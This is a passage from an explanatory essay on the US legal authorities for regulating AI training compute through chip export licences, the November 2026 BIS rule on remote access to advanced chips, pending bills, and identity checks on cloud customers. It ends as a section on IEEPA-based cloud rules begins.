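# Legal bases for regulating AI training compute through chip sales, cloud rental and other existing commerce

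## Why regulators use chip sales and cloud rental to reach AI training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Since 2023, several governments have based legal duties on training compute, usually by setting a compute threshold above which a developer must give the government a notice, a test result or a safety plan. Two recurring thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, from the EU's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, from a short-lived US export framework (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

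A compute threshold has no effect unless a law requires people to act on it. The EU passed a new statute to do this, but US federal officials have mostly had to use older ones, which Congress wrote to deal with weapons, sanctions or wartime factories. They therefore look for a legal hook, which is an act or status that already puts a person under a regulator's authority, such as exporting a chip, and attach the new duty to it. This works when the developer they are worried about has to perform that act, but developers who can avoid it are harder to regulate.

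### How developers train a model, and on whose chips

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, which start out close to random. During training, the developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, measures the error in its prediction of the next word fragment, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. A common approximation is six operations per weight per fragment, so training a model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion fragments takes about 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers then train the model further, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

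Few companies make the hardware used to train AI. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who makes and owns AI hardware, lists six chip designers in its *Methodology*: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. Manufacturing the chips is a separate business, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that a single foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relied on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, could build.

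A handful of very large companies buy most finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Meta rent computing power to outsiders through cloud businesses. Developers rent because a large data centre can cost billions of dollars upfront, and because big operators can run one more cheaply than a newcomer could.

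One sum gives a feel for the quantities. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. In a real training run it manages perhaps 40% of that, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose a developer runs 32,500 of them for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

32,500 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP

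A developer could use half as many chips by training for twice as long. Better chips also reduce the number needed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100s, which brings the number down to about 14,000. A rule based on the number of chips in a building will therefore cover somewhat different people than one based on the number of operations in a training run.

The cluster in this calculation would draw about 41 megawatts before cooling and networking, based on the figure of 10.2 kilowatts per box of eight chips that Sastry and colleagues use. It would be a big industrial site, but the run would occupy only about a fifth of one per cent of the world's stock of AI chips. That stock had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

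### The case for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues set out what has become the standard argument for regulating AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, and anyone who holds a copy can make another. As an example of how hard information is to restrict, they cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and while one developer is using a chip, another can't. They list four properties that make compute useful to regulators: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated.

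Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, most simply by cutting the power. It is also quantifiable, which makes it possible to set a threshold. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but there is no good unit for a research team's talent. Finally, supply is concentrated, so regulators can cover most of the market by placing a duty on a few manufacturers and cloud companies instead of pursuing every developer.

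The argument that training compute is easy to detect now holds up less well. A hall with thousands of chips needs power lines, cooling and building permits, and satellites can see it. But Sastry and colleagues already acknowledged that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, and data centres have since grown. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A training run of 10^26 FLOP once needed one of the largest clusters in existence. It now takes up a small part of such a cluster, where only the operator or the customer can identify it.

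Most product regulation applies once there is a product, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to monitor AI training. The first is that a finished model is very easy to run. A single copy needs few chips, a thief can copy the weights, and no regulator could find every machine that runs them. The second is that a model may do damage before anyone outside the company has used it, for instance if it has access to the company's own code and weights. This second reason makes internal use (use of a model only inside the organisation that trained it) a central case for these laws, but it is also the case that laws about commerce handle worst.

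Compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them as a first filter to select models for notification and testing, whose results would determine any further steps. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less, as ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported. Kaplan also compared three successive Claude Sonnet models that were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. He explained that reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability without improving text prediction. A duty that starts at 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of that year's models from one of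 the leading developers. The EU's lower threshold covers many more models, and Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 will exceed it by the end of 2028.

Sastry and colleagues list other objections, which are threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets, the concentration of power in whoever controls the chips, and small specialised models that are dangerous despite using little compute. They also expect people to evade the controls. Governments have regulated compute anyway, I suspect because the alternatives are harder to administer.

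Compute is legally convenient to regulate because a chip changes hands several times before it trains anything, through sales, exports and rentals, all of which governments regulated long before AI. Cloud rental is the most attractive point to regulate because the cloud company stays in contact with the developer throughout training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud companies to airlines and banks, which the law already requires to check identities, keep records and turn some customers away. A cloud company can tell from billing and hardware data how much compute a customer has used, and it can probably tell training from other work. It can't tell which data the customer used or which safety tests they ran unless it has access to their code. Proposals for know-your-customer checks on cloud clients start from what cloud companies can and can't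 see.

Regulating AI training through chip sales and cloud rental is weakest when a developer has its own data centre. Heim and colleagues wanted to treat a company's in-house computing arm like any other provider, so that no company could escape the rules by describing the use as internal. That seems right as policy, but a government can do it only if its law allows.

### Three layers of authority

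A US federal rule that binds a private company needs a constitutional power and a statute that uses it. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and for economic regulation it usually relies on the Commerce Clause, which covers commerce with foreign nations and among the states. The tests for applying that clause to activity without a buyer or seller are disputed. If an agency fills in the details, its rule must stay within the statute. A President who wants to impose duties on companies by executive order also needs a statute, or one of the few powers that the Constitution gives the office directly.

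US chip export controls rest on three layers of legal authority: Congress's power to regulate foreign commerce, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues under that act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology as an example where a layer is missing. The institute's statute lets it write technical standards and promote voluntary commitments, but not penalise companies that ignore them.

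If a rule exceeds the statute it is based on, Congress can amend the statute, but if the statute itself exceeds Congress's constitutional authority, Congress can only look for another constitutional power to support it.

Most disputes so far concern whether a statute authorizes the rule issued under it, and courts have become stricter on this question. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal fisheries agency had required owners of Atlantic herring boats to pay up to $710 a day for the observers it placed on their vessels. The fisheries statute provided for observers and named three groups of vessels that had to bear the cost, none of which included Atlantic herring boats. The lower courts still sided with the agency because a 1984 precedent, *Chevron*, required judges to accept any permissible reading of an ambiguous statute by the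 agency in charge of it.

Since the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves and no longer defer to an agency just because the statute is ambiguous. An agency's view may still persuade them, particularly if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. Congress can also give an agency discretion through words like "appropriate" or "reasonable", in which case the court decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. An agency that wants to apply an old word such as "export" to a new practice such as remote access to a chip must convince a judge that the word has that meaning.

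How much of this applies to national security law is unsettled. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The law firm Miller & Chevalier observed that the opinion has no explicit exception for national security or foreign affairs. In a sanctions case that Export Compliance Daily (2024) covered, however, government lawyers argued that the President is not an agency, and that judicial restraint in foreign relations comes from the separation of powers and never depended on *Chevron*.

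The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its provisions on judicial review. Someone challenging a BIS rule therefore has more limited access to judicial review than the herring fishermen had in *Loper Bright*. In 2025, the State Department declared that trade rules were a foreign affairs function outside the APA. A former official expected little immediate change in export rules, partly because the Export Control Reform Act already had its own APA provision, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025). However, Donohue (2026) finds that a growing number of national security instruments fall under the APA and that courts have become less willing to defer to the government on national security.

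Under the major questions doctrine, courts also look for clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance, and they do not accept vague wording as enough. Mark and Scher trace the doctrine's modern form to *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court refused to read "best system of emission reduction" as permission to move the country's electricity generation from coal to other sources.

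The Supreme Court's latest ruling on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) came in a tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Once the President has declared an emergency, the act lets the President regulate transactions with a foreign element, including the power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump imposed tariffs on that basis, but six justices held that the act gives no power to impose them. They disagreed about why, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes three camps on the Court, including the dissenters. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine and saw no exception for emergency statutes or foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. A majority therefore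 read an emergency statute closely, though without agreeing to apply the doctrine to emergency powers. Someone defending an AI rule under IEEPA has to answer both groups' reasoning.

Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a federal system for approving AI models, and they mention the more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. That seems right for a licence to train. The doctrine less obviously applies to a duty to file a report, and the case for applying it to a chip export licence is weaker still, because the export statute is meant for licensing exports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* reaches a similar conclusion, finding several existing statutes that could support part of a system for tracking and licensing AI but none that could support the whole.

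### Transactions, conduct and inaction

Three kinds of government action are easily confused. A government can regulate a transaction, as when it requires a licence to export chips or makes a cloud company identify its customers. It can regulate conduct that involves no transaction, as when it requires a developer to report a training run on chips it already owns. Or it can order someone who is doing nothing to act, for example by telling a company with no AI business to build a testing laboratory.

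The herring rule was transactional in spirit, although it applied whether or not anyone sold fish. A vessel's representative had to declare each trip to the agency beforehand, and the duty to carry an observer followed from the declared trip, so a boat that stayed in port had no such duty. Rules that reach AI training through chip sales and cloud rental work the same way. The government can ask for a good deal in return for permission, including promises about how the buyer will later use the chips, but only from people who want that permission.

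A rule on sales could have attached conditions to a purchase of 32,500 chips last year. If none were attached and the government now wants a report on how the owner uses the chips, it would be regulating the owner's conduct rather than a transaction, because the sale is already over.

Whether regulators can reach the use of chips without a sale or rental also depends on the statute's wording. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers the "holding" and "use" of property as well as trade, but only if a foreign country or national has an interest in the property. A purely domestic developer using domestic chips may never meet that condition.

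### Five test actors

Applying each law to the same five simplified examples helps show whom it covers. One of them, the self-supplying lab, does not currently exist.

| Actor | Where its computing power comes from | Its dealings with others |
|---|---|---|
| Renting lab | A cloud company | Pays the cloud company throughout training |
| Owning lab | Chips it bought at home, in its own data centre | Bought the chips; keeps the model for internal use |
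| Self-supplying lab | Chips it makes itself | None |
| Bystander | None; it neither trains models nor supplies the means | None that concern AI training |
| Foreign lab | Any source | Established outside the country that is trying to regulate it |

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Both were reportedly interested in owning hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026. A lab can thus move from renting compute to owning it within a year or two, and a duty that depends on the cloud contract would then lapse.

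xAI, which owned most of its compute before SpaceX acquired it, was the closest match to a lab that owns its chips and keeps its model private. Google's and Meta's AI divisions presumably run mostly on their parent companies' chips. But all three offer models to the public, so a law on selling or releasing models could reach them. A lab that kept its model private would be harder to reach, because it would not be selling or releasing the model.

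Google comes closest to supplying itself. Epoch AI estimates that it holds more AI compute than any other company, because of the TPU, which Google designs in-house. But Google still buys much of the work from other companies. Broadcom supplies the TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates their number from Broadcom's revenue. According to The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design*, TSMC makes them, along with Microsoft's custom chips. A lab that traded with nobody would need its own foundry, its own substitute for ASML's machines and, for a training run like the one calculated above, its own 41-megawatt power station.

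## Chip export licences and the November 2026 rule on renting computing power abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction. Items include software and technology as well as products such as chips. Exporting a chip means sending it out of the United States, and reexporting it means sending it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country, so it can happen without the chip being moved. Since November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has relied on this to control who may rent computing power abroad.

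### How a licence follows a chip

Many licence requirements in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) depend only on the item and its destination, but end-use controls depend on what the recipient will do with the item. For example, a supplier who knows that a machine tool will be used in a foreign missile programme may need a licence even if other buyers in the same country could buy it without one.

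BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, and some of them apply long after the sale. In January 2026 it set out terms in the Federal Register for selling certain advanced chips to China. The recipient must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to US customers.

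TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and a supplier can ship them from there to Malaysia or Norway without sending them through the United States. The US has jurisdiction over such shipments under the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The rule covers nearly every leading AI chip because chip designers use American design software and foundries use American tools. A seller in Taiwan may therefore need a US licence to supply a buyer in Malaysia.

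Controls based on destination let a Chinese company buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which introduced a licence requirement based on where a company has its headquarters. The requirement applies to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or one of the roughly two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. These places are called "restricted countries" below, and the companies "restricted companies". BIS had to confirm on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied to these companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

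A restricted company that couldn't buy chips could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, ranking far higher than expected given their economies. Some of the chips were probably smuggled into China, but Chinese customers hardly needed smuggled chips when a data centre in Malaysia could sell them computing power over the internet.

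### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, published five days before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country but relaxed the requirement for favoured destinations. A first tier of 18 countries faced few limits. Most other countries outside the embargoed group each had a national allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's power, calculated by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation.

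Companies could avoid the national caps by qualifying as approved data-centre operators, which required them to meet security standards and accept limits on where they built. An operator with the broadest approval could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the first-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. The framework also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

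Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The rule was not formally repealed until the rule of November 2026. No court ever had to decide whether an export statute can support a cap on the share of a company's computers kept in a given country.

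### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, while still open to public comment. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from restricted countries using US chips in overseas data centres to train advanced models. BIS disclosed in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule.

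The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, when the sender has "knowledge" that they are destined for a foreign data centre that gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved. Suppose a Dutch company orders 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at about 36,000 TPP each, and has one Chinese customer. The supplier needs a licence for the shipment if that customer will rent more than 333 of the chips, because their total TPP then exceeds 12 million.

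"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A chip seller must therefore investigate people it has no contract with, and the Dutch company has to keep records good enough to satisfy a supplier who is answerable to BIS.

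A restricted company can't avoid the requirement by renting through a middleman. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers a customer outside the restricted countries who trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. A Singaporean developer with no Chinese owners could count toward the threshold because it works for a restricted company. The requirement therefore extends well beyond training, and an operator would need to know its customers' business as well as their ownership.

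An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several buildings either, because BIS adds up the access provided across "linked data centers". These are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if they are linked only digitally. Large cloud companies run their networks roughly this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would count them together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies.

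The requirement continues after delivery. If the Dutch company had no restricted customers when it bought the chips but takes on a large one a year later, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, for which the company itself needs a licence. This applies to whoever holds or is responsible for the chips, even if they had no part in importing them, and WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres run by US companies. Suppliers who ship without a licence must notify recipients that such a change would need BIS's authorisation, which makes it hard for recipients to plead ignorance later.

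The EAR normally exempt a foreign-made product if American content makes up only a small share of its value. A company that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on this exemption, so building the chips into a foreign server doesn't exempt them. BIS allows no licence exceptions under the new section and reviews applications case by case. Katten points out that direct sales to restricted companies mostly face a presumption of denial, so in principle a Chinese company has a better chance of getting approval to rent the best chips than to buy them.

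Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS didn't define "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it may be reasonable to expect the 12 million TPP threshold to be the guide.

The rule exempts only one type of use, commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips in Frankfurt to rank its product listings, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The chips must do nothing else for that customer, and the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so an operator who can't inspect the customer's code has to rely heavily on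 the customer's promise. Katten also found that the explanation BIS published with the rule contradicts the operative text. Under the explanation, operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

BIS separately added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. It doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore fill a Malaysian data centre without a licence for each shipment, but it still needs a licence if it rents too much of that capacity to restricted companies. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions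 or a lower status in the export control system.

### How much computing power 12 million TPP buys

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives its TPP, and dividing the threshold by that gives the number of chips:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore crosses the threshold. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware:

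| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is small next to a frontier training run. The run of 10^26 FLOP calculated earlier used about 43 times as many chips. On the same assumptions, 758 H100s would produce in 90 days:

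758 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

They would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence.

A company that stays just below the threshold can still train a useful model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its 2024 V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Training it on 758 H800s would take about five months. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a restricted company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It could hardly combine them for one large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly,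 but it could use them for separate experiments or to serve finished models. A low threshold limits how much a company gains by splitting its work among operators.

TPP measures the speed of hardware, not how long a customer uses it. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for an afternoon is above BIS's threshold, while one who rents 500 for three years is below it. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the customer is training a model. This means BIS doesn't have to inspect the customer's work, but it can't use the rule to learn how large anyone's training runs are.

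### Whether a new use is a transfer

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit any product, software or technology to the user. It repeated that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and cloud companies relied on it in building their businesses. A customer in Beijing who rents a chip in Johor never receives the chip, so it is hard to call the rental an export.

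For new shipments the rule mostly avoids this difficulty. It requires a licence to deliver the chip to Johor, which is plainly an export or a reexport, and the planned rental is only the end use that triggers the requirement. BIS has regulated missile and nuclear work in the same way for decades. A challenger could object to the threshold or the burden of the customer checks, but would struggle to argue that BIS has no power over the shipment.

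BIS's power over chips that are already installed is less clear. BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer. The statutory definition supports this position because it includes a change of end use and doesn't require the item to move or change owners. The 2009 opinion weakens the position less than it might seem to, because its reasoning was that nothing passes to the customer, which doesn't settle whether the chip has acquired a new use.

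A data centre could answer that the end use has not changed, because it bought the chips to rent them out and is still doing so. If "end use" meant whatever each tenant computes, a busy cloud company would make thousands of in-country transfers a day. BIS avoids that result by counting only changes to a prohibited use, but then the scope of "transfer" depends on which uses BIS chooses to prohibit, and BIS could regulate almost anything people do abroad with American technology. BIS's reading is easiest to defend when an operator turns a whole cluster over to one restricted company for several years, and harder to defend for short rentals on shared machines.

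Data centres that already served restricted companies when the rule took effect are the hardest case for BIS. Their chips had the same use on 20 November as on 18 November, so there was no change that BIS could call a transfer. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would exempt operators from. Under the rule, operators who continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". This is a threat to withhold their next shipment of chips, which BIS clearly has the power to do. The threat may be enough to make them comply, because an operator that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

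BIS also argues that some of these data centres were already breaking the law. It says the headquarters-based control of 2023 applies when a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than 50% of the computing power. On this view, supplying a small facility that rents 60% of its 200 chips to a Chinese company needed a licence, even though the facility is far below 12 million TPP. A Chinese company renting 40% of a site with 100,000 chips would have been outside the old control and is covered only by the new one. BIS encourages companies that violated the older requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

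This reading surprised the industry. The 2023 control covered chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country, and National Law Review notes that BIS had not expressly included computing power delivered as a service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable, and the Legal 500 analysis assumes that US export controls did not previously bar such rentals. A company facing a penalty would argue that it had no fair notice, and its best evidence would be the 2009 and 2014 opinions. A violation has consequences beyond a single fine, because the EAR also forbid people to use or service an item they know was involved in one.

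The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets the government control, so BIS would no longer need to describe a rental as an export or a transfer. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued its rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently assuming that it needed a change in the statute.

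Opponents of the rule will rely heavily on this history. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court counted it against the agency that Congress had considered and rejected similar programmes. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would also give more weight to a view that BIS had held since 2009 than to one it adopted in 2026. In the House, 369 members voted to grant a power that BIS now claims to have had for years. That vote isn't conclusive evidence that BIS lacked the power, since legislators often vote to settle a doubt, and a House vote can't change the meaning of a 2018 statute.

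BIS's published case for its authority seems thin by comparison. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The Export Control Reform Act covers some services directly, because it lets the government control what Americans do abroad in connection with listed dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. BIS relied on that connection in May 2025 when, Mondaq reports, it warned that supplying chips or services to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms was a red flag for those uses. The 2026 rule applies without any link to weapons or spying, so it has to rest on BIS's power over the chips.

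The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, and by early December nobody appeared to have challenged it in court. Because judicial review of BIS's rules is limited, a challenger would have to either argue that BIS acted wholly outside its statute, which courts seldom accept, or wait for a penalty and contest that. A data centre operator that depends on American chips may prefer to apply for a licence instead.

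### Chips and developers outside the rule

The definitions that give BIS authority over chips abroad do not cover chips sold and used within the United States. A sale from a US distributor to a US developer is not an export, and an in-country transfer can take place only within a foreign country. Bringing a chip from TSMC's plant in Taiwan into the United States is not a reexport, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. A lab that owns its chips and uses them in the United States therefore performs none of the acts that the statute covers. BIS has no licence to withhold and no occasion to ask what the lab is training, even if the training run is a hundred times the size that would trigger the rule abroad.

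The renting lab is in the same position if its cloud company keeps the chips in the United States, and so is that company's Chinese customer. National Law Review points out that the text of the new section does not cover computing power rented from a facility on US soil. A restricted company that would exceed the threshold by renting chips in Amsterdam could therefore rent identical chips in Virginia, from the same American provider, without falling under the rule. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies, but under emergency powers rather than export law.

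Some of this gap is tolerable if the policy aims to keep computing power from foreign rivals, because the government has other ways to deal with a data centre in Virginia, including ordinary courts and police. The gap is much more serious for a government worried about dangerous models regardless of who trains them, because most of the leading American developers can do their largest training runs in the United States.

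The restrictions on a foreign lab depend on who owns it. A French developer with no restricted owners or customers can buy thousands of H100s for a data centre near Paris, and its supplier needs no licence because BIS repealed the worldwide requirement that would have covered the sale. The developer only has to receive the notice about later changes of use. A Chinese developer has to stay under the threshold, find an operator with a licence, or use other chips.

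Huawei's Ascend chips are the most obvious alternative, but BIS claims authority over many of them too. In May 2025 it published guidance that using Chinese advanced chips, including the Ascend line, "risks violating" the EAR. BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, under which a chip is subject to US jurisdiction if Huawei or its foundry used American software or equipment to make it. Producing or selling such a chip may have required a licence that nobody had, and anyone who uses the chip knowing of that violation commits another. BIS advised companies to check with their suppliers that the required authorisations were in place.

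The guidance can deter a bank in Dubai or a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur, because they could lose their American suppliers. It probably does little to deter a Chinese lab that already can't buy the best American chips. The EAR also doesn't cover a chip that a company designs and makes with tools free of US technology, wherever the chip goes, so it wouldn't cover the chips of a foreign lab that supplied itself this way. As China replaces American tools in its chip plants, more of its computing power will fall outside US export law.

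Until then, a Chinese designer that wants the best manufacturing has to use a foreign foundry, and the November rule tightens control over this route too. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the foundry or packaging company can show that they are not. It has now removed some of the ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is in a country that faces licence requirements. This applies wherever the foundry is, since BIS again relies on the American technology in the foundry's equipment.

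### The bills before Congress

WilmerHale reported on 18 November 2026 that the Remote Access Security Act had not become law. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced. If enacted, it would give BIS much firmer authority over existing rentals. It might also narrow the gap for data centres on US soil, since remote access means a foreign customer using a chip from another location, whether the chip is in Virginia or Johor. The bill would still not cover an American lab training on American chips.

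The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for verifying their location, and exporters to report signs that chips had been diverted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for US chipmakers, opposed the Act in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), calling the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Location data would help BIS find a diverted chip, but a customer in Shanghai could still remotely use a chip that is where it should be in Malaysia.

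The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. The bill is meant to stop an administration from licensing sales too freely, so it would constrain BIS without giving it new authority over AI training.

Sponsors of export bills often try to attach them to the annual defence authorisation bill, because Congress passes one every year. In 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips, but negotiators left it out of the final bill for fiscal 2026. The fiscal 2027 defence bill is the obvious one to attach the pending measures to. All of these measures apply only when there is a foreign buyer, a foreign user or a chip leaving the country, so a developer that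 buys chips and trains models at home would have no new obligations to BIS even if Congress passed them all.

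## Identity checks on cloud customers under emergency powers

Export law does little to regulate foreign companies that rent chips inside the United States. The Commerce Department tried to cover such rentals using the emergency powers in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In January 2024 it proposed that US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that train large AI models.

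### A 2015 emergency about hackers

The proposed identity checks rest on a national emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 in response to cyberattacks from abroad. Foreign hackers often rent American servers, attack from them, and move to other servers before investigators can get a court order. To make this harder, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and keep records on them (Hayes, Tremaine et al., *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*, 2021). Banks have similar duties under know-your-customer rules.

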